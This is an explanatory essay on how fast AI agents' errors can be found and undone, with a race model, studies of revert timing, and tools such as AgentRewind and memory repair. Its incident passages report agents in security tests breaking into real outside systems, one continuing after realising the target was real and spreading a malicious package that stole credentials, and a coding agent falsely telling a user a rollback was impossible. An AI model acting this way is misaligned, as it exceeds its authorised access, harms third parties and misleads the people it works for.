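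The delay gave Ethereum's developers time to write new software and its users time to debate it. In July most of the network adopted a version that transferred the ether to a new program, from which The DAO's investors could withdraw it. All other transactions, including those made since June, stayed as they were.

Ethereum acted about a month after the theft, while Flow's $3.9 million was out of reach within hours. The difference was where the assets had gone. The Ethereum attacker had not been able to sell the ether or send it to an exchange, so no buyer had paid for it and no bridge had paid out against it. Likewise, about 98.7% of the counterfeit tokens on Flow never left the attacker's accounts, so Flow could destroy them without taking anything from anyone else.

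The correction on Ethereum still split its users. Some believed that nobody should alter a blockchain's record for any reason, because people rely on it being permanent. They kept running the old version of the software, in which the attacker still had the ether. That version became a separate currency, Ethereum Classic.

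## The race between finding an error and building on it

Ethereum's users had a month to decide whether to reverse the theft because The DAO's code stopped the attacker from withdrawing the ether. Most mistakes don't come with a delay like this. Once an agent merges a faulty change, anyone can start using it, so how hard it is to roll back depends largely on whether someone finds the error before others build on it.

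### A simple model

The model below uses invented numbers for illustration. Suppose people find errors at a constant rate δ, and a change gains dependents at a constant rate μ. If finding an error takes 5 days on average, δ is 0.2 per day. If the first dependent arrives after 2 days on average, μ is 0.5 per day.

At these rates, ten days would bring two discoveries and five dependents on average. Two out of seven events are discoveries, and the same proportion holds for the event that comes first:

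chance of finding the error first = δ / (δ + μ) = 0.2 / 0.7 ≈ 29%

A company can improve its chances with a holding period, during which people may inspect the change but nobody may build on it. If the hold lasts h days, the formula becomes:

chance of finding the error first = 1 − e^(−δh) × μ / (δ + μ)

The term e^(−δh) is the chance that the error is still unnoticed when the hold ends. For a 3-day hold, it is 55%. In those cases the ordinary race begins, and the company loses it 71% of the time. The company therefore loses overall in 55% × 71% = 39% of cases and finds the error first in the other 61%.

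| Length of hold | Chance of finding the error first |
|---|---|
| None | 29% |
| 1 day | 42% |
| 3 days | 61% |
| 7 days | 82% |
| 14 days | 96% |

Constant rates are a weak assumption because automated tests catch some errors within minutes, while the errors they miss can last for months. Suppose people find half of all errors after an hour on average and the other half after ten days. The overall average is still about 5 days, but without any hold the chance of finding an error before anyone builds on it is now 57%, because errors in the quick half are almost always found in time. An average detection delay is therefore of little use without the spread around it.

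The two rates also affect each other. The person who builds on a change is often the one who notices an error in it. The colleague who wrote the invoice module, for example, might have wondered why a $20 product cost 2000. A hold keeps these people away, so it may also slow discovery. If nobody looks at the change during the hold, the chance of finding the error before someone builds on the change falls back to 29%. If people are waiting for the change and all start using it as soon as the hold ends, the error has to be found during the hold, and the chance of that is 45% for a 3-day hold.

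Finally, the model treats every error as one that somebody will find eventually. If 40% never come to light, the 29% becomes 17%.

### How fast the closure grows

The work needed to undo an error found late depends on whether dependents gain dependents of their own. If only the original change gains them, at an average rate of μ per day, the dependency closure contains an average of 1 + μt items after t days, counting the change itself. If every item in the closure gains new ones at that rate, the average is e^(μt).

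| Days since the change | Only the change attracts dependents | Every item attracts dependents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 12 |
| 10 | 6 | 148 |

The two kinds of growth hardly differ for the first day or two, so a company can't tell from early experience which one it faces. The second column can't keep rising like this, because a company has only so many programs and people. Many dependents also have no dependents of their own, like the bug fix in the invoice module.

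With the second kind of growth, the damage depends heavily on whether people find errors faster than others build on them. If δ is larger than μ, the average closure at the time of discovery has δ / (δ − μ) items. For example, if finding an error takes 1 day on average and a dependent arrives every 2 days, the average is 2 items. If δ is equal to μ or smaller, the average is infinite in the model. Most errors still do modest damage, but the few that stay hidden for a long time do more than all the rest combined.

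### When rolling forward becomes cheaper

Rolling back a change can still make sense after one module depends on it, because the company can revert the change and repair that single module. The rollback window is the period during which rolling an action back takes less work than rolling forward. It usually lasts for a while after the first dependent appears.

Suppose a revert takes half an hour, plus three hours for each dependent it breaks. Rolling forward takes five hours to work out a correction, plus an hour and a half to adapt each dependent.

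| Dependents | Cost of rolling back | Cost of rolling forward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 hours | 5 hours |
| 1 | 3.5 hours | 6.5 hours |
| 3 | 9.5 hours | 9.5 hours |
| 10 | 30.5 hours | 20 hours |

The window for undoing a change closes once it has three dependents, direct or indirect. If μ, the rate at which an item attracts dependents, is 0.5 per day, the average change reaches that point after 6 days if only the change itself attracts dependents, but after 2.8 days if its dependents also attract their own. If finding an error takes 5 days on average, the company finds about 70% of errors in time in the first case and 43% in the second.

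Both costs keep rising after the window has closed, so the company still has a reason to look for the error. It would roll forward whether it found the error on day 10 or day 20, but finding it on day 20 would cost more.

Some rollbacks also have a fixed deadline. Railway's archive for MySQL goes back seven days, Atlassian could return to any point in the previous 30 days, and a trader on Nasdaq ordinarily has 30 minutes to complain. After the deadline, the rollback is no longer available, even if nobody has built on the mistake. If people find errors at a constant rate and take five days on average, about a quarter of errors would outlast a seven-day archive, but only one in 400 would outlast a 30-day one. A company can extend such a deadline by paying for more storage, but that does not keep the rollback window open.

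One piece of an agent's work can have several deadlines for undoing it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), a paper on supervising agents, recommends deciding before deployment whether each class of action is reversible, compensable, pausable or irreversible. It notes that snapshots, cancellation windows and message retraction solve different problems, and that reverting a local file does not retract a release. If an agent edits a file, publishes it and emails customers about it, the file may stay recoverable for a month, while the email may be impossible to retract after a few minutes. Someone who checks only whether the file has a backup would overestimate how much time is left to undo the work.

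### How long errors go unnoticed

Some of the older evidence on detection delay comes from Linux. *Impact of Tool Support in Patch Construction* (Koyuncu, Bissyandé and colleagues, 2017) compared three kinds of bug fix merged into the kernel up to October 2016 and measured how long developers took to revert the ones they later rejected.

| How developers made the fix | Share they later reverted | Median delay before the revert |
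|---|---|---|
| With a tool that applies a standard pattern | 0.32% | 20 days |
| By hand, after a bug report | 2.81% | 60 days |
| After a warning from a bug-finding tool | 0.27% | 250 days |

The 250-day figure should carry little weight because it rests on only about two reverts, or 0.27% of the roughly 730 fixes of that kind listed in the study. The 60-day median for hand-written fixes is more reliable because it comes from more than 100 reverts. If errors are found at a constant rate, that median implies an average of 87 days. If dependents arrived every two days, developers would then find the error before the first dependent arrived only about 2% of the time. The kernel can tolerate such delays because small fixes there attract far fewer dependents than that, as the Minnesota case showed, but a company whose other programs use an agent's work on the first day could not.

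These delays include the time developers took to agree on a revert and get it through review, so the errors were found somewhat earlier than the reverts. But Koyuncu and colleagues counted only explicit reverts, leaving out errors that developers fixed with new code or never found.

In *Who Finishes the Job?*, the closest newer measurement for agents, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) followed 4,505 merged pull requests by coding agents for 30 days each. They looked for a later pull request that fixed a problem the first one had introduced. Two people labelled a sample of the possible fixes, and an AI model judged the rest. They confirmed a fix for 4.5% of the pull requests, and half of the fixes within the 30 days arrived in the first week.

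Fitting a constant rate to this pattern gives an average delay of about 11 days. With μ still at 0.5 per day, the chance of finding the error before anyone builds on it would be 15%. But the study covered only the first 30 days, and half of the reverts of hand-written fixes in Linux came after 60 days. The true average is therefore probably longer, though these data can't show by how much.

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues also found that agents' pull requests had 1.62 times the odds of needing a fix as people's pull requests in the same repositories. The estimate has a wide range of uncertainty, from 1.10 to 2.39. More fixes could also mean that reviewers check agents' work more closely and find a larger share of its faults.

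*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of one company, found no such difference. Developers followed up AI-written pull requests with a bug fix within a week 5.3 percentage points more often than other pull requests, but they also followed them up with new features 4.8 points more often, so they were mostly just busier. The study's measure was much cruder, because it counted any bug fix by the same author in the same repository. By that measure, 45.5% of all pull requests had a fix within a week, ten times the share that Takerngsaksiri's group confirmed in a month. The confirmed fixes are much better evidence for the timing of errors.

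All of these studies cover code, which people read and run every day. Two incidents from 2026 show how long an agent's action can go unnoticed when nobody is looking. In both, agents taking part in tests got into the real systems of outside organisations. The OpenAI dates come from The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, and the Anthropic dates come from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

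| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What the agents reached | Non-public statistics of Medicare, Australia's health insurance system | Systems of three organisations |
| When they did so | 18 June | April at the earliest |
| When the company found out | August | 24 July |
| When it notified those affected | 10 September | 27 July |

Both companies found these breaches only because they reviewed old records after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI models, in July. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and by the next day had identified all three incidents among 141,006 test runs. The evidence had been in its records since April, so most of the delay came from not reviewing them rather than from any difficulty in recognising the errors.

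The victims would have taken even longer to notice. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, accepted that the Medicare breach might never have been discovered without his company's email.

OpenAI then added a second delay by not telling the Australian government straight away. Kwon said the company had wanted to understand the facts first and had learned that it is better to inform people "even with partial information". The government heard about the agent's action 84 days after it happened. For someone who has to limit the damage, the delay lasts until they know about the error, even if somebody else found it earlier.

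Two incidents that made the news show that a company with ample resources to read its agents' records can leave them unread for months. Two such cases can't establish what is typical, though, and breaking into a website is different from merging a pricing change.

### How soon others build on a change

The other rate, μ, is harder to measure because most dependents leave no record. Researchers can at least measure how soon later commits alter the lines an agent wrote. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) analysed 854,139 lines that agents and people added to 215 repositories. Within 14 days of merging, later commits had changed or deleted 9.6% of the lines written by people, 12.0% of those written by Devin (an agent that works largely on its own), and 8.3% of those written by agents that a developer supervises.

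At a constant rate, a line would last between about 110 and 160 days. If the only way to build on a change were to edit the same lines, people would find more than 95% of errors before anyone built on them. But a pull request usually has many lines, and an edit to any of them can cause a conflict in a revert. More importantly, other code can depend on a change without editing it, as the invoice module did with the pricing function. These figures are a reasonable guide to how soon Git will report conflicts, but not to how soon other work will depend on the change.

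At the other extreme, in one incident that Anthropic found, its model Claude Mythos 5 was trying to win a hacking exercise that it took to be a simulation. It published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which programmers download Python software. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but by then it had run on 15 real systems.

One of those systems belonged to a security company that installs new packages automatically to scan them. The hidden code copied the company's credentials, and Claude used them to get into more of the company's infrastructure. This is the second kind of growth from the model, in which one consequence leads to the next. Finding an error within an hour would be fast in most offices, but here it was too slow, and removing the package could not take back the credentials.

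So μ varies with the kind of work an agent does. It can be close to zero for a small fix in an old driver and 15 an hour for a package on a public registry. A company would do better to estimate μ for each kind of action than to rely on an average.

### Ways to gain time

The most direct way is to find errors sooner. In the model, cutting the average time to find an error from 5 days to 1 raises the chance of finding it before anyone builds on it to 67%. That is better than a 3-day hold, and nobody has to wait. OpenAI now monitors its models in real time during tests, and an alarm goes off if one misuses the internet. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, this allowed the company to alert the government of New South Wales to a later breach within 48 hours.

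Checking takes computing power and attention. OpenAI's models are also searching its old records for past incidents. Information Age puts the cost of that search at over $500,000 a day, with about 7,000 dedicated processors and 50 petabytes of data. That figure is for a very large backlog, not live monitoring, and few companies have a backlog that size. Smaller companies still have to deal with false alarms. If most alarms are false, people may start to dismiss them, much as they click through permission prompts.

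A holding period is easy to run but delays every change, including the good ones. Suppose an agent makes 100 changes, of which 5 are faulty, and the company holds each change for 3 days. In the model, the share of faulty changes it catches before anyone builds on them rises from 29% to 61%, or from 1.4 to 3.0 of the 5. The 100 changes wait a combined 300 days, or nearly 190 days for each extra error caught in time. That much delay might be well worthwhile for changes to prices or payments, but it would make no sense for a change to a logo.

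Many projects already have an unplanned hold, because changes wait for review. In the Linux study, the median wait was 2 to 4 days. In vLLM and SGLang, two open-source projects for running AI models, half of all pull requests merge within about a day, but the slowest tenth take more than two weeks, according to *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026). A change that waits unread delays work as much as a planned hold, with almost none of the benefit. The wait is more useful if someone tests the change during it, as Amazon does between the two steps of a two-phase deployment.

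A separate branch lets work continue in the meantime. The agent, and anyone who knowingly joins it, can build on the change there and drop the whole branch if the change turns out to be wrong, without touching the main version. But the main version keeps changing too, so someone still has to fit the change to other people's work when the branch is merged. If the agent had kept its cents change on a branch for ten days, the colleague would have written the invoice module for dollars. Git might then have merged the branch without a conflict, and the invoices would have been wrong from that moment.

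The last option is to delay only what leaves the company. Programs inside the company keep running, while emails, orders and payments wait in an outbox. Strom and Yemini's method does this for crashes, where the wait lasts only until the logs are up to date. For mistakes, the wait has to be much longer. At the model's rate of discovery, holding a message for one day would catch 18% of errors. The pricing company would have had to hold its client's report from day 4 to day 10, and a report that late may be of no use to the client.

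A short delay before an action takes effect can still help when errors show up quickly. A person who sends an email to the wrong address often notices within seconds, so holding the email for even half a minute helps. An agent has usually moved on to its next step by then, so the delay helps only if something checks the message before it goes out.

Different actions call for different delays. *When Agents Act Unwatched* argues that the less repairable an action is, the more evidence and independent review it needs beforehand. The race model is a reason to consider also how fast others will build on it. An internal note that few people read can go out at once. A change to a function that forty programs call should wait, even though Git could revert it in seconds, because by the end of the day reverting it might break several of them.

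### Do faster agents shorten the window?

*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined pull requests in which agents tried to fix slow programs, and found that projects accepted half of the successful ones within 1.2 hours. That leaves little time for anyone to find a fault before the change goes live. If other agents then build on the change within minutes instead of days, μ rises sharply. In the model, doubling μ alone lowers the chance of finding the error first from 29% to 17%.

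Evidence for such a change in open-source projects is still weak. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merged faster than people's in every quarter it covered, but it calls the effect negligible. Projects have also become more careful. In the public repositories that *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) examined, the share of agents' pull requests merged without review fell from over 50% in about mid-2025 to roughly 12% by February 2026, slightly below the share for people.

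It's also not clear that developers change agents' code sooner than people's. Rahman and colleagues ran 22 analyses comparing Devin's code with human code across repositories. When the analyses treated each line as independent, 15 showed that developers changed Devin's code sooner. But lines in one repository tend to change together, and after the researchers accounted for this, only 3 analyses did, no more than chance would produce. Code from supervised agents generally lasted longer than people's. However, the agents wrote all of this code before August 2025, in projects where people still did most of the later work. The results might be quite different for a team whose agents mostly build on each other's code, like Lopopolo's at OpenAI.

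The usual reply is that agents find errors faster too. If both rates double, the chance stays at 29%, since it depends only on their ratio. The study by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues gives the reply some support, because the same agent that wrote the faulty pull request also opened 69.6% of the confirmed fixes. The study's figure doesn't show who noticed the errors, though, since a person may have spotted them and asked the agent to correct them.

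An agent may also be badly placed to find its own mistakes, because it made them for reasons that still seem good to it. An agent that believes prices should be in cents will write tests that expect cents. The three incidents at Anthropic went three different ways:

- Mythos 5 considered early on that it might be attacking the real internet, decided that it wasn't, and never went back to the question. When real scanners began to install its package, it took them for part of the exercise.
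- Opus 4.7 realised that its target was real and continued the attack anyway.
- An internal research model worked out that its target had nothing to do with the exercise, and stopped.

Anthropic warns against concluding much from three uncontrolled cases. But the agent's own checking helped only in the third, and by then the agent had already broken in. A separate checker with different instructions and no stake in the earlier reasoning would probably work better.

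Even if detection keeps pace with building, people do not speed up. After someone finds an error, somebody usually has to confirm it, decide what to do and get permission, and others can go on building in the meantime. If this takes r days, the chance that a rollback still meets no dependents is:

δ / (δ + μ) × e^(−μr)

| | Rollback starts immediately | Rollback takes a day to arrange |
|---|---|---|
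| Average of 5 days to find an error, 2 days to build on it | 29% | 17% |
| Both ten times faster | 29% | 0.2% |

At the faster pace, a change gains an average of five new dependents during a day of deliberation. It would help to treat blocking further use of a suspicious change and reverting it as separate decisions. Blocking requires much less certainty and is easy to lift if the alarm was false. GitHub could no longer switch back because the West Coast servers kept accepting writes while its engineers worked out how to do it.

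## What undo tools for agents restore, and where they stop

Blocking further use of a faulty change stops the damage from growing, but someone still has to undo the change. Some tools for agents undo it by returning everything to a saved checkpoint. Others trace what the error touched and repair only that. The survey *Always-On Agents* found that both kinds of tool are still rare.

### Checkpoints in commercial tools

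Replit saves checkpoints while its agent works. According to the company's documentation, a checkpoint covers the project's files, the conversation with the agent and any connected databases, so one rollback can return all three to the same moment. If a rollback restored only the files, the old code might run against a database in a newer format, and the conversation would still refer to code that no longer existed.

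In July 2025 these checkpoints let Jason Lemkin recover his database, although the agent had told him that a rollback was impossible. According to his posts at the time, the database held records on more than 1,200 executives. An AI model can give a confident answer about backups without checking them. Had Lemkin believed the agent and rebuilt the records by hand, he would have had two versions to reconcile once he found the checkpoint, as PocketOS presumably did. The opposite mistake is worse, because an agent that wrongly expects to be able to undo a deletion may go ahead with it. The only reliable test is to try the restore, preferably into a separate copy. In Lemkin's case, rolling back probably risked little of anyone else's work, because he was still building his application.

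When Anthropic introduced the rewind function in Claude Code in September 2025, it explained that rewinding undoes Claude's own edits to files, but not the user's edits or the effects of shell commands. For example, rewinding does not restore a file that Claude deleted with `rm`. It also does not normally undo edits from another session running at the same time. Anthropic therefore recommends using version control as well.

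The narrow scope helps people who share a project with the agent. A tool that restores only the files the agent has edited can overwrite a colleague's work only in files that both the agent and the colleague have changed.

### How AgentRewind works

In the system that Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, describe, the agent itself decides when to go back. A checkpoint is a pair:

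d_t = (c_t, s_t)

Here c_t is the agent's context at step t, and s_t is the state of its workspace, the folder of files it works in. The system saves a checkpoint each time the model makes a decision. A rewind goes as follows:

1. The agent concludes that it is stuck and asks for a list of earlier checkpoints, with a summary of what it did after each one.
2. It chooses a checkpoint and writes a note about what it tried and why that failed.
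3. The system stops the agent and restores the workspace. It deletes files that did not exist at the checkpoint, brings back files that have disappeared since, and reverses other edits.
4. It cuts the agent's context back to the same point and adds the notes from this rewind and any earlier ones.
5. The agent continues from there.

The system reads the earlier part of the run from a log instead of running it again, so an email the agent sent before the checkpoint does not go out twice. The system can't undo anything outside the workspace, such as network requests or calls to other companies' services, so an email sent after the checkpoint stays sent.

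A rewind also leaves a gap inside the workspace when the workspace is itself a Git repository. It restores the files but leaves the repository's history unchanged, including any commits the agent has made. Only 2 of the 82 test tasks were set up this way, but programmers often start a coding agent in the top folder of their repository.

### What the AgentRewind tests found

Zhuang and colleagues tested the system on MettleBench, their own set of 82 engineering tasks. Each task has 5 to 12 requirements, and the agent can't see the list. When it submits its work, a program checks the requirements in order and describes the first one that fails. A run ends when the agent meets them all or fails on the same requirement five times in a row.

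The researchers compared four strategies with two models from OpenAI:

| Strategy | Tasks completed, GPT-5.4 | Tasks completed, GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Continue from the current state | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Start again from the beginning, with notes on earlier failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Continue, but have another model review every action in advance | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| Rewind to a chosen checkpoint | 87.8% | 51.2% |

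With GPT-5.4, rewinding completed about 72 of the 82 tasks, compared with 51 for continuing. With GPT-5.4 mini, rewinding's lead over starting again in completed tasks was not statistically significant. The poor result for advance review is weak evidence against approval in general, because the reviewer was a small model and the system blocked an action whenever it could not read the reviewer's answer.

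One task shows where the gain comes from. The agent had to repair a library that reads astronomical images, and then catalogue a set of image files. Six of the files were broken on purpose, to test that the library rejected them, and the agent had to leave them unchanged. With each strategy, GPT-5.4 mini got into difficulty at the catalogue step:

- When it continued, it had run the catalogue program with a wrong setting, which replaced the six broken files with valid ones. It later made new broken files, but their contents did not match the originals. It met 9 of the 10 requirements.
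- When it started again, it got the original files back each time but lost its repairs to the library. After 26 restarts, it met 8 requirements.
- When it could rewind, it made the same mistake with the setting and went back to just before it ran the catalogue program. It kept the repairs, recovered the files, chose the right setting and met all 10.

Here everything worth keeping came before the mistake, so a checkpoint protects it well, just as a database log protects the writes made before an error. In the pricing example, the work worth keeping came after the mistake.

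Rewinding can also help an agent that has already failed. The researchers took 50 failed runs and gave two copies of the agent another try from the same state. The copy that could rewind completed the task in 30% of cases, and the other did so in 8%. The gain was smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of command-line tasks, where rewinding raised the success rate from 78.7% to 83.1%.

The researchers then removed one part of the system at a time:

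| Version, with GPT-5.4 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Full system | 87.8% |
| Files go back, context stays | 65.9% |
| Files and context go back, but without notes | 51.2% |
| Context goes back, files stay | 43.9% |

The two lowest results are worse than never rewinding (62.2%). If a rewind restores the context but not the files, the agent finds changes it has no record of making. Without notes, it is likely to repeat its mistake.

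*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* gives another reason to think the notes matter. It used an AI model to examine records of 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The model judged that restoring the agents' own state would have been enough in only 35. In 56 runs, it attributed the failure to the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so agents restored to an earlier point would have done the same thing again. Nobody reran the agents to check these judgements.

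Agents also need to notice that something is wrong. In 72% of the 95 runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. MettleBench makes errors much easier to notice because a program reports after every submission that a requirement is still unmet, while an agent that merges a pricing change gets no such report.

### Tracing the damage in databases and computers

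Returning to a checkpoint discards all later work, including work unrelated to the error. Database researchers were looking for a more selective repair long before AI agents existed. *Recovery from Malicious Transactions* (Ammann, Jajodia and Liu, 2002) considers an attacker whose transaction has already committed.

Suppose an intruder changes the price of a product from $20 to $2:

| Transaction | Reads | Writes |
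|---|---|---|
| T1: the intruder changes the price | Nothing | Price |
| T2: a customer orders ten | Price | Order total |
| T3: another customer moves house | Nothing | Address |
| T4: the shop calculates its revenue | Order total | Revenue |

The repair starts with T1 and follows the "reads from" relation. T2 read the false price, and T4 read the total that T2 calculated from it. The database undoes T1, T2 and T4 and keeps T3. An ordinary log records what each transaction wrote but not what it read, so the database has to collect additional information for the repair. The simplest version requires the database to stop during the repair, while later versions let new transactions run.

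This saves T3, but it deletes a real customer's order. *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2010) presents Retro, a system that repairs a whole computer after a break-in and tries to save such work too. While the computer runs normally, Retro records which programs used which files and other data. During a repair, it reverses the intruder's actions and then reruns the legitimate actions they influenced. To save time, it skips actions that the repair does not actually affect.

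If the shop used this approach, it would rerun T2 at the correct price, and the order total would change from $20 to $200. That is the right result for a program that adds up revenue, but the customer agreed to pay $20 for ten items and might have bought one or none at the real price. Software can't work out what a person would have decided by repeating a calculation with corrected data, so someone has to ask the customer.

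### Repairing an agent's memory

*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies tracing and re-execution to agents with persistent memory, which save notes in one conversation and read them in later ones. A false note can affect many conversations, and deleting it doesn't remove the conclusions the agent has already drawn from it.

For example, a travel agent might have a note saying that a customer will pay up to $400 a night for a hotel, when the note really belongs to a different customer. The agent concludes that the budget is $400, plans a search, runs it and recommends a hotel for $380. It also saves a new note that the customer books hotels at up to $400. Once someone has identified the false note, the repair has five stages:

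1. **Build a graph.** The software links each note, conclusion, plan, action, result and answer to whatever it used. It takes these links from identifiers that the agent recorded as it worked.
2. **Trace the effects.** Starting from the false note, it follows the links to everything that may depend on it. A step does not count as affected just because it came later.
3. **Look for other support.** A conclusion or plan can stay if it also cites a source that the error did not reach. If the agent had also found the $400 in an unaffected booking record, its conclusion about the budget would stand.
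4. **Plan the repair.** The software deletes the false note and marks unsupported steps as invalid. It can also quarantine notes that the agent derived from the false one, which keeps them for inspection but stops the agent from reading them.
5. **Replay selected steps.** The agent repeats only the affected steps that could have influenced its final answer, in their original order, and then writes a new answer. It reuses the results of unaffected steps.

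The third stage keeps an item if at least one of its sources is good, even if others are false. Suppose the plan cites both the false budget and a correct note that the customer wants to visit Lisbon. The software would keep the whole plan, even though the note contains nothing about the budget. It would also keep the search results, because they came from a plan that counts as supported.

The rule for derived notes is lenient too. A derived note counts as supported if its history leads back to anything trusted, even just a message from the user. An unsupported note still stays active unless it repeats a specific detail from the false note, such as a number or date, that no clean note contains. For example, "books hotels at up to $400" could be deactivated, but "likes expensive hotels" would stay active.

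### How long the memory repairs last

Wang and colleagues tested the method on 150 constructed cases in shopping, travel and customer support. In each case, they planted at least one false note that changed the agent's final answer. They measured how often the repair produced a correct answer, then asked the agent the same question again with its repaired memory to see whether the error came back.

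The last column below follows from the two before it: it is the number of cases in which the answer was correct both times.

| Method | Correct after the repair | Of these, wrong again later | Correct both times, of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace, then replay selected steps | 85.3% | 26.6% | 94 |
| Trace, then replay nearly every step | 84.0% | 7.1% | 117 |
| Let an AI model decide what to repair | 77.3% | 12.1% | 102 |
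| Erase the whole memory | 40.7% | 19.7% | 49 |

Selective replay, the researchers' method, gives the best immediate result of the approaches they compared, but a simpler method that relies on an AI model's judgement produces more lasting repairs. Replaying nearly everything produces the most lasting repairs, but it takes an average of 24 calls to the model per case, compared with 9.8 for the AI model's judgement and 5.7 for selective replay. Selective replay may be good enough for a restaurant recommendation, but a 27% chance that the error returns would be hard to accept in an agent that issues refunds.

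The average also combines kinds of error with very different results. When the error was an outdated note that should have disappeared after an earlier update, it returned in 78.1% of the repaired cases.

The test provides little evidence about cleaning up derived notes. Of the 143 derived notes the software checked, 141 counted as supported, and it quarantined none. The repair consisted mostly of deleting notes the researchers had already identified as false and repeating the steps that had used or produced them.

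On 50 further cases adapted from another benchmark, most with several false notes, the method recovered 68.0%, and the next best method recovered 54.0%. The error returned in 5.9% of the recovered cases. All these results come from running each method once with GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

The method also works only if someone knows which notes are false and the agent has recorded what each step used, and a company may lack either one. If a link is missing from that record, the repair misses the later steps connected through it.

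### Why the type of action is not enough

Wang and colleagues repair the state an agent stores, and they note that their rollback can't undo irreversible effects elsewhere. *Revisable by Design* treats this as the basic limit on any agent, because the state of the world often can't be restored even though the agent's context always can.

The paper sorts actions into four classes. Besides reversible, compensable and irreversible actions, it has a class for actions that change nothing, such as reading a file, which it calls idempotent. From these it calculates a reversibility ratio for a task:

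ρ = tools that are idempotent or reversible / all tools available for the task

If an agent has eight tools and two of them send emails or make payments, ρ is 6/8, or 0.75. The paper describes the ratio as known before the agent starts.

The classes help an agent choose how far to go back when a user changes their mind mid-task. The paper's method finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request, returns to just before it, and keeps everything earlier. In one test, an agent had already sent a proposal for an indoor dinner when the user asked for an outdoor barbecue instead. The agent kept its eight earlier steps of research and drafting, compensated for the proposal, and made a new plan from there.

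Across the main tests, this method scored 3.07 out of 5 for quality, about the same as the 3.17 for starting over. It discarded an average of 0.78 completed steps per run, compared with 11.41 for starting over. The tools were simulated, so no real person received the proposal.

However, the classes belong to types of action and do not change with time. For a reversible action A with inverse A⁻¹, the paper requires only this:

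A, A⁻¹ = no change

This describes an undo that comes immediately after the action. By day 3 in the pricing example, the sequence was different:

A, B, C, A⁻¹

B is the invoice module and C is the nightly job. The inverse leaves both working only if it commutes with both, and it does not. The same change was therefore reversible on day 0 but at best compensable by day 3, because undoing it then also required the company to adapt the module and convert the stored totals.

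When the method looks for conflicts, it checks only compensable and irreversible actions. Once it has chosen a point to return to, it runs the inverse of every reversible action after that point, without checking whether anyone has used the results. In the paper's example, creating a file is a reversible action, and its inverse is deleting the file. If a colleague has since added three pages to the file, the deletion removes those too.

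The paper tests what happens when the user's request arrives later. In simulated runs without a real AI model, the average number of discarded steps rose from 0 when the request came before the first hard-to-undo action to 2.10 when it came after the last. The average rose because the agent itself had done more by then. Each action stayed in the same class throughout, since the simulation included nobody else who could build on it.

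A better scheme would classify an action at a particular time. An agent could treat merging code as reversible at first, then check what has come to depend on it before undoing the merge. That check requires a list of dependents, which the four classes do not provide.

### What restored agents do to outside services

Shortening an agent's context always works, but it can remove the record of actions that haven't been undone. Suppose an agent pays a $500 invoice, gets stuck on a later step and goes back to a checkpoint from before the payment. The money is gone, but the agent's context no longer shows the payment. Unless the agent learns of it from a note or log, it may pay again.

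Payment services have a standard protection against repeated requests called an idempotency key, a label the sender attaches to identify the request. The service ignores a second request with the same key. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* explains that this can fail with an agent because the model writes the request from scratch each time. If software calculates the key from the text, "Invoice for June" and "June invoice" produce different keys, and the service accepts both payments. The paper cites a security analysis that demonstrated double payments after a rollback in existing agent software.

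Duplicates can also occur without a rollback, when a reply goes missing and the agent can't tell whether its request succeeded. In one benchmark the study cites, simply retrying duplicated the effect in 53% of trials. In another, attaching a key to every request that changed something reduced duplicates from 28% to 4%.

The study compares several recent systems that try to deal with such effects:

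- ACRFence keeps a log of irreversible actions, so that a restored agent can reuse the recorded result instead of acting again.
- Cordon holds outgoing actions in an outbox until it has checked them together.
- Planarian records a compensating action for each change to a remote system and runs these actions during a rollback.

Each of these reduces the risk at a different point. An outbox helps only until the action is sent, and works much like the older solution to the output commit problem. A log prevents duplicate payments but does not refund the first one. A compensating action can fail, such as when a shop refuses to cancel an order. The study concludes that none of the systems it compares removes the need to reconcile effects that have already reached outside services. Someone still has to find out what the service did and agree on a correction.

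### Testing rollback while others keep working

An agent's rollback tool could work perfectly on its own task and still destroy a colleague's work. None of the evaluations of agent tools described here measures this:

| Evaluation | What happens between the error and the repair | Does anyone else build on the agent's work? |
|---|---|---|
| AgentRewind | The same agent continues in its own workspace | No |
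| Memory repair by Wang and colleagues | The same agent finishes its conversation with the user | No |
| *Revisable by Design* | The user's new request arrives right after the first hard-to-undo action | No |

In 92 of the 95 failed runs in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, no action touched a shared or outside system, so these runs do not supply the missing evidence.

In the race model, these tests effectively set μ, the rate at which others build on the agent's work, to zero. The rollback therefore always comes before anyone builds on the error, however long the error goes unnoticed. The success rates measure how well an agent can recover from its own mistakes when nobody else is involved, but not whether a rollback is still a good idea after a day or a week of other people's work.

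If the pricing company had kept all its code in one shared workspace and used AgentRewind on day 10, it would have lost the invoice module, the bug fix and the new logo. A test that checked only whether the pricing function returned dollars would still have passed.

Tracing would leave the logo alone, but if the records covered only what the agent did, the colleague's invoice module would not appear in the graph. The software would then correct the pricing function and leave the module reading dollars as cents. The memory test comes closest to checking for such side effects, since it counts how many correct notes survive a repair. But these notes all belong to the agent under repair, and no other person's program relies on them.

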